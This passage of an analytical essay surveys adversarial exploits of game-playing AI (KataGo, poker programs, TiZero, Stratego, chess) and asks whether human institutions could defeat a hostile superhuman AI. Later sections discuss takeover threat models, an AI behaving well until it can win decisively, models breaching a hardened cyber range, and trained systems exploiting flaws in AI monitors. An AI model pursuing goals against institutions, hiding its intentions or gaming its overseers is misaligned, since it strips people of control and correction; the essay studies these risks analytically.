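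The attacker did nearly as well with one or two ordinary bet sizes as with dozens, which shows that most of the damage came from the way the programs grouped their cards. The experimental program in the last row, by contrast, distinguished every hand but knew only a few bet sizes. When the attacker kept to those sizes, it lost 536 mBB a hand, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the program was safe. However, an exact best response with the same sizes would have won 90 mBB a hand, and the attacker won 2,403 when it had 56 sizes to choose from.

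The result for Slumbot also depended on the attacker. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, the attacker won only 763 mBB a hand because it made large bets too early. It won over 3,700 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round before betting. Timbers and colleagues later trained a general-purpose attacker, without that poker-specific restriction, against a reproduction of Slumbot, and it won 1,259.

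People didn't find these gaps, and they couldn't use the attack at a poker table. The attack requires knowing how the program would act with every hand it might hold, but a human opponent sees only how the program acts with the hand it has. The cyclic attack in Go is easier for people to copy because it is a general plan.

### Overnight repairs at the poker table

Two poker programs completed soon afterwards resisted attack much better. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta, computes a new strategy during each hand from the actual cards and bets. When its developers ran Lisý and Bowling's attack on it, the attacker lost more than 350 mBB a hand with every set of bet sizes they tried. The experimental program shows why this result doesn't prove DeepStack is safe, but few other published attacks on strong programs have failed.

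Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading specialists in January 2017 by an average of 147 mBB a hand over 120,000 hands. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus used aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which top players didn't generally use at the time.

The match lasted 20 days, so the professionals had time to compare notes and look for weaknesses. Each night, Libratus's software searched for bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its precomputed plan covered poorly. It then computed proper responses to some of them and added these to the plan. The experimental program had this kind of gap, playing well until an opponent bet an amount it didn't cover.

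Libratus's repairs used the professionals' bets only to decide which part of the game to solve next. The new responses assumed a perfect opponent rather than these four professionals, so they were less likely to open a new gap elsewhere. KataGo's repairs trained it on examples of particular rings, and new adversaries soon found others. Libratus's developers could also compute a good response directly, which nobody can do for a ring on a full Go board.

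However, only four people looked for weaknesses in Libratus during the match, and they had just 20 days. Its developers never released it, so nobody outside the project could train an attacker against it.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) counts DeepStack and Libratus among the programs that approximate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, exact equilibrium play never loses on average if the players alternate roles, but it wins less than it could against weak opponents. The paper tests a program that learns from an opponent's earlier hands. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, it won about 1 big blind a hand from flawed players, while a program that ignores those hands won 0.5.

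Murgoci and colleagues report that their program still does well against equilibrium players. Equilibrium players don't try to exploit their opponents, so this result doesn't show that the program is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against one who chooses at random.

### Searching for mistakes in football

Google Research Football is a simulated football game in which a program controls ten players and the game controls the goalkeeper. TiZero, the leading program in 2024, had trained for 45 days. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic search for starting positions in which TiZero plays badly.

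They divided the pitch into 160 zones according to where the ball was, and collected 51 reference teams to compare with TiZero. Of these, 48 were earlier versions of TiZero and three were simple built-in teams. The search repeatedly took a position, moved the players and ball slightly at random, and measured

$$\text{regret}=V(\text{reference team},\text{TiZero})-V(\text{TiZero},\text{TiZero})$$

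Here *V* is 1 if the first team scores the next goal, −1 if the other team does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps. High regret means that the reference team handles the position better than TiZero would against the same opponent. For each zone and reference team, the search kept the position with the highest regret and used it as a starting point for further changes.

In random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference teams, but in about 90% of the positions that the search found, a nominally weaker team did better. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal.

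The search can place the players anywhere, so most of these positions may never occur in a match. They are closer to the altered Go boards that Lan and colleagues studied than to the cyclic attack. Each regret estimate also averages only four games, so some of the high estimates that the search keeps will be high by chance.

One weakness does look exploitable in a match. TiZero's players always sprint, and its defenders try to block an opponent instead of tackling. In one example, an attacker with the ball walked slowly past three defenders and scored. An opponent can choose to walk in any match, but Samvelyan and colleagues don't report full matches against a team that does.

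### League training in a fighting game

*FightLadder* (2024) compares five training methods in the video game Street Fighter, including fictitious play, policy-space response oracles and the league training that DeepMind developed for AlphaStar. The researchers trained attackers against the resulting agents and also let people play them. Both the attackers and the people could exploit every agent, including the league-trained ones. (*Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from 2026, includes the same study as a chapter, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

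This is the most direct evidence that adding trained exploiters to the practice opponents doesn't guarantee robustness. But the league was a small academic version of AlphaStar's, and none of these agents was known to be superhuman. In a separate test, an agent from the same project completed the single-player game in just over 60% of attempts. That was better than people with a few hours of experience, but it isn't expert play.

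Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, studied how practice opponents affect robustness by training agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Agents that had practised regularly against fixed outside opponents were the hardest to beat for four outsiders: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, their average rank was 17.7. Practising against a wider range of opponents therefore helped the agents against outsiders but made them worse against agents trained mainly through self-play.

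Cycles were also common among the best agents. In 15% of the groups of three that Ananda Kumar drew from the top 20, each agent beat one of the others and lost to the third. The figure would be 25% if every pairing were a coin toss, so chance could create some cycles when agents are closely matched. Even so, the results were far from a simple ranking, at least at the skill level the study reached.

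### Programs that the best humans couldn't beat

DeepMind trained its Stratego program, DeepNash, towards equilibrium instead of using ordinary self-play. In Stratego each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, so a program that plays predictably gives information away. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people online in 2022.

People often cite DeepNash, a Stratego program, as an example of how to avoid the weaknesses of self-play, but there is little evidence for this. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), the best human players stayed ahead of every Stratego program until Ataraxos, the program presented in that paper. DeepNash is trained to approach equilibrium, but a neural network that falls short of equilibrium can still have large gaps. Stratego is too large for anyone to compute how far short DeepNash falls.

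Ataraxos, a Stratego program that combines self-play with search during the game, beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. Its training used a small fraction of the computing that earlier programs had used. The one-sided match is good evidence of strength but weaker evidence about the program's worst case, because one person can try only a few ways to beat it.

A match in Fog of War chess gave the human a better opportunity to find a weakness. In this version of chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a program called Obscuro that played the world's top-ranked player 20 times over two days. The player could study the first ten games overnight, but Obscuro still won the match 16–4. But one night is very little time, and each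 player had only three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. The people who learned to beat KataGo, by contrast, had the adversary's games to study.

The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* faced more sustained pressure. It learned through plain self-play, without a league or human games, in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the strongest human player over 256 games and the second strongest 32–18. An expert playing 256 games had a good chance of noticing any simple weakness that people could trigger reliably. This is the best evidence here that ordinary self-play can produce an agent that people find hard to exploit, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that other kinds of attackers could find.

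### Do anti-computer strategies still work in chess?

Chess players once had reliable ways to trouble computers. Engines of the 1990s and early 2000s calculated short tactical sequences extremely well but judged long-term plans badly. Players therefore locked the pawns, avoided exchanges and slowly prepared an attack too many moves ahead for the engine's search to reach. Garry Kasparov won a game this way against X3D Fritz in 2003. The engine moved its pieces back and forth while he advanced on the other side of the board.

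A more extreme example is Hikaru Nakamura's win in a 2008 online blitz game against Rybka, then the strongest engine. Nakamura locked the position and waited. Rybka had more material and rated its position as better, so it made a bad pawn advance to avoid a draw under the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Nakamura then broke through and won the game in 271 moves. This was a blind spot in the full sense, because Rybka badly misjudged a position that Nakamura had created on purpose.

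No human player seems to have recently beaten a leading engine at full strength this way. Engines now search much further, and since 2020 the leading ones have used neural networks to judge positions, which made them far better at long-term play. They can still misjudge a fortress, a position in which the side with less material has a defence that can't be broken down. However, a player who builds a fortress usually gets a draw, whereas the old strategies could win. The methods that worked in 2003 and 2008 therefore probably no longer win games, although part of the underlying weakness remains.

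The rules of chess may also make its engines safer. A chess player can often make a moderate mistake and still draw, but Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws, and capturing one large group can outweigh a lead of more than a hundred points. An attacker therefore has to provoke a larger error in chess than in a close game of Go. But nobody appears to have published an attack on a leading chess engine on the scale of the one against KataGo, so chess engines' resistance to human tricks is not strong evidence that they have no exploitable gap.

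### What makes a gap less likely?

A program is most clearly protected from such gaps when its game is small enough to solve. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, which leaves about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. As Lisý and Bowling recount, a program called Cepheus essentially solved the two-player version in 2015, using more than 900 processor-years of computation and 11 terabytes of storage. Researchers can calculate Cepheus's exploitability directly instead of inferring its safety from failed attacks. No-limit hold'em, Go and Stratego are far too large to solve this way.

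In larger games, training towards equilibrium helps only if the program solves something close to the real game. The four poker programs that lost more than 3,000 mBB a hand also approximated an equilibrium, but of a version of poker with simplified cards and bets. DeepStack improved on them mainly by recomputing its strategy during play.

DeepStack's search accounts for the hands that either player might hold and looks for a balanced strategy that an opponent can't easily exploit. KataGo's search looks for strong moves using a value network that may rate a doomed ring as safe. Poker search also uses learned estimates, so it isn't immune to the same problem. But the difference suggests that the amount of search matters less than whether the search can correct the mistake that the attacker relies on.

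The evidence for training against varied opponents is mixed. Such training made Exploding Kittens agents harder for outsiders to beat and reduced forgetting in AlphaStar's league, but it wasn't enough in Street Fighter. One reason is that self-play and its variants train a player to do well against the opponents it meets, without trying to list every way of beating it. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes searching for many different strategies on both sides at once. The paper tests this only in small games such as Pong and cat-and-mouse.

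Repairing weaknesses between games has worked best in practice in Libratus's match, where each repair took a night and the opponents had only a few weeks. It has worked less well for KataGo, where each repair took months and attackers could then train against the repaired version. Speed probably explains part of the difference, and access may explain the rest, because the professionals never had a copy of Libratus to practise against.

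### Who was looking?

Whether a program held up depends heavily on who tried to beat it:

| Program | Game | Who or what looked for gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style program | Go | Trained attacker | Attacker won about 65% at 800 visits |
| Four competition programs | No-limit hold'em | Simple search algorithm | All lost more than by folding every hand |
| DeepStack | No-limit hold'em | The same algorithm | Attack failed |
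| TiZero | Simulated football | Automated search for positions | Weaker teams did better in about 90% of them |
| Agents from five training methods | Street Fighter | Trained attackers and people | All exploitable |
| Libratus | No-limit hold'em | Four professionals over 20 days | Program won |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | One leading player | Program won |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | One leading player over two days | Program won 16–4 |
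| Self-play agent | Generals.io | Strongest human, 256 games | Program won 189–67 |

Automated attacks succeeded in four of the five rows where researchers tried them. The programs in the last four rows faced only people and beat them all, but they may still have serious gaps. Before 2022, KataGo would have been in the same group, because its weakness to rings became visible only after researchers trained an adversary against it.

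The first five rows are not a fair sample of superhuman programs. DeepStack beat professionals, and the Go program may have been superhuman, but the other programs weren't known to be better than the best humans. Weaker programs presumably have more gaps for an attacker to find.

### Failed attacks and missing tests

Published attacks also give a distorted picture because a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Suppose that a share *r* of serious attacks succeed, and that researchers publish a share *s* of the successes and *t* of the failures. The success rate in print is then

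$$\frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)t}$$

If half of all attacks succeed, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten, the published success rate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Nobody knows the real values of *s* and *t*, so this calculation can't correct the published rate, but it shows how large the distortion could be.

Other omissions make gaps look rarer than they are. Most strong programs have never faced a trained attacker, and their developers often don't release them. An attack may also fail only because the attacker stopped too soon or used the wrong method. Lisý and Bowling's experimental program looked safe until they allowed more bet sizes, and the team that attacked KataGo nearly cancelled the run that found the cyclic attack.

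The choice of target could bias the results in either direction. Wang and colleagues picked KataGo partly because they expected it to be hard to exploit, which makes their success more informative. But the easiest programs for researchers to attack are those they can download and run without much computing power, and these may not resemble the strongest private systems.

If a program learned mainly through self-play in a game too large to solve, and a capable attacker can run a frozen copy of it for as long as necessary, the evidence supports a more than even chance that the attacker will find a serious weakness. The sample is too small and selective to justify a precise percentage. For programs clearly better than any human, it consists mostly of Go programs, and the main contrary result is DeepStack, if it counts as superhuman.

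Weaknesses that people discover by themselves in a short match are much rarer. Kasparov and Nakamura found some in older chess engines, and one team found a way to beat OpenAI Five repeatedly. But leading players found no winning method against Libratus, Ataraxos, Obscuro or the Generals.io agent. Go is the only game here in which a trained attacker is known to have found a weakness in a clearly superhuman program that people could then exploit by hand.

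## What does this imply for an AI facing human institutions?

Some researchers worry that an AI that plans better than any human could pursue its own goals even if governments, companies and other institutions tried to stop it. KataGo is far stronger than people on average, yet it can lose repeatedly to an amateur who knows its weakness. This may offer some hope that institutions could also beat such an AI by exploiting its weaknesses.

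### The argument from gaps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the hopeful argument is:

1. An AI that plans better than people on average will still misjudge some kinds of situation badly.
2. Human institutions can bring about some of those situations on purpose.
3. Institutions are numerous, differ from one another and change their methods when they fail, so between them they will try many approaches.
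4. They will therefore find a gap they can use before the AI has won.

The research on games supports the claim that such gaps exist, at least in programs that learned through self-play, but it is much less certain that opponents will find them in time.

Several writers reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a superintelligence that has to play chess with only its king and pawns. Even an inexperienced player with a full set would beat it, because cleverness can't make up for the missing pieces. Institutions start with most of the world's money, weapons and legal authority, so they might have a similar advantage even if they don't know of any weakness in the AI.

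However, an opponent who exploits a weakness can overcome a large head start. Pelrine beat KataGo this way even after giving it nine handicap stones. An AI that found a comparable weakness in an institution might also win from far behind.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that people facing such an AI would have help from "short-term" AI systems, which produce work that people can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. The worrying opponent would be a "long-term" AI that carries out its own strategy over years. They compare the conflict to a contest between two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

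They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, engineering and much of science. But they think its advantage shrinks as plans get longer, because events further ahead are too hard to predict. An advanced weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but it has no such advantage for the weather in several months. A plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves would be similarly unreliable.

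As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and future doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. They take this as a sign that raw intelligence matters less in jobs that need long-term decisions. But the executives' average score also rises with the size of the company, from about 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest, which suggests the opposite. Differences between people may also be a poor guide to an AI far outside the human range.

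Chess is an awkward precedent for Barak and Edelman's view that people with AI tools could compete with an AI. They note that teams of a human and a chess engine used to beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. They would answer that chess is far more predictable than politics or business.

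A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a good planner doesn't need to predict chaotic events. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. An AI could likewise avoid situations it handles badly, but only where it can recognise the weakness. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, so it did not try to avoid rings of stones.

Another objection, posted under Barak and Edelman's essay, is that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so they would have to show that no such strategy exists. This is the argument from gaps with the roles reversed, because the AI is now the side that needs to find only one weakness in its opponent.

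Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on institutions. They regard established ways of organising knowledge, work and government as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against the risks of AI and call resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks.

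Neither essay argues that institutions would outwit a superhuman strategist. Narayanan and Kapoor find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organisations to keep control of AI. But resilience would matter even if they are wrong, because an institution that survives a defeat can try again.

### How opponents found the known gaps

The people and programs that beat game-playing AI had advantages that institutions might lack in a real conflict.

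| Contest | Could opponents run a copy? | Number of tries | Cost of losing | Did the AI adapt? | Who found the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Yes | About 500 million training steps | Computing time | No | A trained adversary |
| AlphaStar, live rematch | No | One game, after five against other versions | A lost exhibition game | No | One professional |
| One-on-one Dota 2 program, 2017 | No | More than 1,000 games | A lost game | Only when OpenAI retrained it | Professionals and visitors |
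| OpenAI Five in the Arena | No | More than 7,000 games | A lost game | No | One expert team |
| A real conflict | Perhaps, or only a related version | Unknown, possibly one | Possibly permanent defeat | Probably | Unknown |

Losing had almost no consequences in any of the games. Players could try a strange idea, fail and start again from the same position. None of the programs automatically learned from a defeat, so a method that had worked once would usually work again.

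KataGo is the most important case because it was clearly superhuman in ordinary play, and it counts against the hopeful argument. Many people with different styles used it and could run as many games as they liked, but its weakness to rings of stones became known only when researchers trained a program to beat it.

These players may not have been looking very hard for weaknesses, since most wanted to learn from KataGo and nobody offered a large reward for beating it. Institutions fighting a dangerous AI would have a much stronger motive, but motive alone didn't help the professionals who played Libratus for 20 days.

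The remaining gaps may also be hard to find. Wang and colleagues expect a program to discover the easy exploits through self-play during training and learn to resist them. An AI trained on records of human conflict might similarly be best prepared for the methods that institutions normally use. It would then be vulnerable to methods that look foolish or pointless to an experienced official, much as the opening moves of the cyclic attack look to a Go player.

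The Go results therefore support a narrower hope, that an institution with a copy of the AI could train an adversary against it before any conflict, study how the adversary won, and teach people to do the same. That is roughly how Pelrine learned to beat KataGo. This approach depends much more on having a copy and enough computing power than on the number or variety of institutions.

A copy of an older version might not be enough to develop an attack that works on the current one. When Wang and colleagues tested their adversary at different stages of its training, the attack it had learned against an early KataGo network worked poorly against later ones. But people have used the cyclic attack on programs whose networks they had never been able to query. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could therefore develop a method on an open system and use it against a closed one.

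### How much do repeated tries help?

Institutions might succeed through sheer persistence, even if each attempt had little chance. If every try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Human teams won about 0.6% of their games against OpenAI Five in the Arena. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 45% after 100 independent tries and 95% after 500. If institutions could make hundreds of independent attempts, even a very strong opponent would probably lose at least once.

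Real attempts aren't independent, because they all face the same AI. If it has no gap that institutions can use, the five-hundredth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Let *g* be the probability that a usable gap exists, and let *p* now be the chance that each try finds it if it does. The formula becomes

$$g\,\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]$$

Institutions' chance of success can't exceed *g*, however many times they try. The next table compares three cases in which a single try has the same 0.6% chance of success.

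| Chance that a usable gap exists | Chance per try if it does | 1 try | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 45% | 95% |
| 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 26% | 30% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.6% | 6% | 6% |

We can't distinguish these cases by the success rate of early attempts, but they have very different implications for persistence. The attempts will also resemble one another if institutions employ people with similar training, follow the same manuals or use the same software, so a hundred agencies using one plan are closer to one attempt than to a hundred.

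Later attacks can also be more or less likely to succeed than earlier ones. Institutions can share what they learn, as players did online during the Arena, and build on methods that nearly worked. But an AI that learns from each failed attack will be better prepared for the next.

A further problem is that institutions may not survive to make another attempt. Suppose that a usable gap certainly exists, but each failed try has a probability *d* of ending in permanent defeat. If they keep trying for as long as they can, the chance that they succeed before being defeated is

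$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.6%, institutions eventually succeed about 38% of the time if one failure in a hundred is permanent, and about 6% of the time if one in ten is. If every failure is permanent, they have only one try and succeed 0.6% of the time.

The formula gives one way to measure the value of resilience. If one failure in ten is permanent, reducing that to one in a hundred raises the overall chance of success from about 6% to 38%. Making each attempt ten times more likely to succeed would instead raise it to 39%. Backups, spare capacity and limits on the damage from any one failure may therefore help as much as better ways of finding gaps.

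A long series of small conflicts would let institutions study how an AI fights, so an AI that understood this would have a reason to avoid one. It could behave well until it was able to win decisively. Whether an AI would wait in this way is uncertain, and one that planned badly might act too soon, but institutions can't assume that they will have smaller conflicts to learn from first.

Rapid progress could also give institutions fewer tries. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use Go in *The Problem* to argue that AI can move quickly from below human ability to far above it. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If other abilities improved that fast, institutions would have little time to practise against an AI of roughly their own strength.

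### Institutions have gaps too

An AI could also be the one to find the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well AI models can break into computer systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The network had strong security controls, and nobody had planted a way in.

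Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that a security company helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Two models still found ways through, even though specialists had tried to make the network secure.

Attempts were also cheap. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so 500 runs would cost about $84,000. If an AI had an independent 0.6% chance of breaking into each of 500 organisations, it would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one. More institutions means more people looking for the AI's weaknesses, but also more targets for the AI. How much a single break-in matters depends on what the organisation controls and how closely it is connected to others.

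However, the AISI test is weak evidence about institutions that respond to an attack. The network had automated protection, but neither people nor another AI investigated suspicious activity. Like a frozen KataGo, the network couldn't change its defences after the attacker had tested them. An alert security team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, and longer to notice the slower GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 42.6 hours.

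Other conditions also helped the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and some of the network's standard Windows protections, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. But AISI thinks better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results.

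The pace of improvement may matter more than the result of any one test. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had completed a much harder simulated attack. Organisations often need more than eight months to replace equipment, retrain staff or change their rules.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the slow pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. If they are right, people will have more time to adjust to AI in ordinary use. But an institution that is slow to adopt new technology may be just as slow to repair its defences, so in a conflict the same delays could help the attacker.

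### Can either side practise or learn?

KataGo became strong by playing itself tens of millions of times, and an AI can't practise like that against a real government. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try another move. In the real world actions have lasting effects, and a failed one may alert the other side.

They also argue that learning from final results gets much harder as plans get longer. Suppose each step of a plan has a probability *δ* of leading to a dead end. The chance of completing *H* steps, and so learning whether the whole plan works, is then

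$$(1-\delta)^H$$

If the chance of failure at each step, *δ*, is 1%, an AI completes a 100-step plan 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. An AI trained by trial and error would therefore have little direct experience of long conflicts with institutions. It would have to rely on history, simulations and skills learned elsewhere, which makes gaps in its strategy more likely.

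Institutions would be inexperienced too, since they have never fought such an AI. But they might have one large advantage if they held a copy of it. They could put the copy in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and see what it did, which is impossible with a human opponent.

An AI could practise on parts of an institution, even if not on the whole. Many organisations run the same software, so an attacker can install a copy and test it in private. Organisations' procedures are also often public. It is much harder to simulate realistically how a cabinet, a central bank and several thousand employees will react together in a crisis.

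The AI might also learn during the conflict, which a frozen program like KataGo could not do. According to Zorz, the models in the AISI test formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks.

Barak and Edelman doubted in 2022 that learning on the job would change an AI much. They estimated that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while developers would train future AI on about a trillion. Many of an AI's basic abilities would therefore be fixed before anyone used it. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, which by their estimate is about 37 years of a worker's reading and listening. That total may count the same text many times, and it doesn't measure what the model learned, but it suggests that an agent can now work through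 a lot of new material in a single task.

Learning during a conflict would help an AI against a trick that it notices and survives. It would help much less against a blind spot like KataGo's, which gave the program almost no warning, because the AI can't correct an error in time if the first sign of it is a decisive defeat.

### Can AI systems guard other AI systems?

Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI systems to monitor other AIs and to protect computers against attack. This would give institutions some of their opponent's speed and skill, but they would then rely on systems that may have weaknesses of their own.

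*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay by members of the team that attacked KataGo, develops this objection. Many plans for making AI safe use a "helper" system to train or check a "main" system. For example, the helper might rate the main system's answers, and training then makes highly rated answers more common. If the helper rates some bad answers highly, training will tend to find and reinforce them.

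This can happen without the main system intending any deception, because the training procedure itself searches for the helper's mistakes, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary searched for KataGo's. An essentially mindless process could exploit a helper, and a capable AI doing so deliberately might be more effective.

The essay rates the risk as high when a helper's ratings directly train the main system. It rates the risk lower for tools that only inspect a finished system, because the main system has less chance to learn by trial and error what will pass the inspection. But if developers use the results to decide which training runs to continue, they may select systems that fool the inspection. The essay's risk ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

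One reply is that people can correct the helper whenever the main system finds a flaw in it. The flaws would then require extra time and human feedback but would not make the method fail. This seems reasonable for work that people can judge themselves, but less convincing for work too complex for them to check, where they would most need an AI helper. According to the essay, the main system might also find new flaws faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well.

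Using several AI guards might not solve the problem, because they could share the same weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from different developers, but all three misjudged rings of stones. If an institution used two guards trained by similar methods, an attack that fooled one might well fool the other.

Barak and Edelman also propose that AI could help people write far more formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it has certain properties. This defence doesn't depend on an AI guard recognising an attack. A correct proof covers every possible input, including those no tester has thought of, so in that respect verified software is more like the solved form of poker than a Go program that has survived some attacks. However, the proof covers only the properties its writers specified, and it can't guarantee that an employee won't give an attacker access.

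The essay on vulnerable systems proposes a more general answer, which is to design safety methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved have weaknesses. It calls this "fault tolerant alignment" and says the idea needs further work. It also notes that a weakness in a well-behaved AI need not be dangerous. Its main concern is weaknesses in the systems that people rely on to keep another AI in check.

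### Do results from self-play carry over to language-model agents?

Many of today's most capable AI agents are built on language models. Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. KataGo learned one game by playing itself, so we can't predict from its particular weakness what a language-model agent will misjudge.

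Language models should be less prone to this kind of gap because they learn from a much wider range of situations and people can explain a trap to them in words. KataGo had to train on many ring positions to get better at judging them. An agent might be able to apply a written warning immediately, though it could still miss a disguised version of the same trap.

Other differences suggest that a language-model agent may be easier to exploit than a Go program. A Go opponent can only make legal moves, while someone attacking an agent can choose almost any text, document or situation. Go programs are also trained solely to resist an opponent, whereas a general agent is trained for many other aims as well. Thinking before acting would not necessarily protect an agent either, since KataGo examined millions of positions and still lost.

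There is direct evidence that language models are exploitable. The essay on vulnerable systems cites a 2022 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which a language model remained exploitable after substantial adversarial training. A few years later, a report quoted by the University of Edinburgh found that a better understanding of how models work had advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner". The contest is less one-sided than in Go, where adversaries have so far overcome every repair that researchers tested.

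Much of this research concerns whether someone can manipulate a model into breaking its developer's rules. An institution might use such manipulation to mislead or stop a hostile AI, but an attacker could also use it against the institution's own AI systems. Breaking rules is a different failure from misjudging who is winning a conflict, so a model could resist manipulation very well and still make serious strategic mistakes.

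Kapoor and colleagues (2026) see a different limitation, a growing gap between agents' performance on tasks with easily checked results and their performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. A long conflict with human institutions would also be open-ended, so agents might handle it much worse than their success at hacking or programming suggests.

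However, this is evidence of weak average performance, not of a blind spot that an opponent can trigger in an agent that otherwise plans very well. Better models may remove this weakness, but the experience with KataGo suggests that some blind spots could remain even then.

The AISI results can't fill this gap in the evidence, because AISI tested how well the models attacked, not how well they resisted an opponent. The results do show how quickly information about one model can go out of date. Someone who had studied only GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy, would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra. Institutions that found a weakness in one model would have to test each new model to see whether it was still there. It might be gone from the next model, or it might persist for several generations, as KataGo's did.
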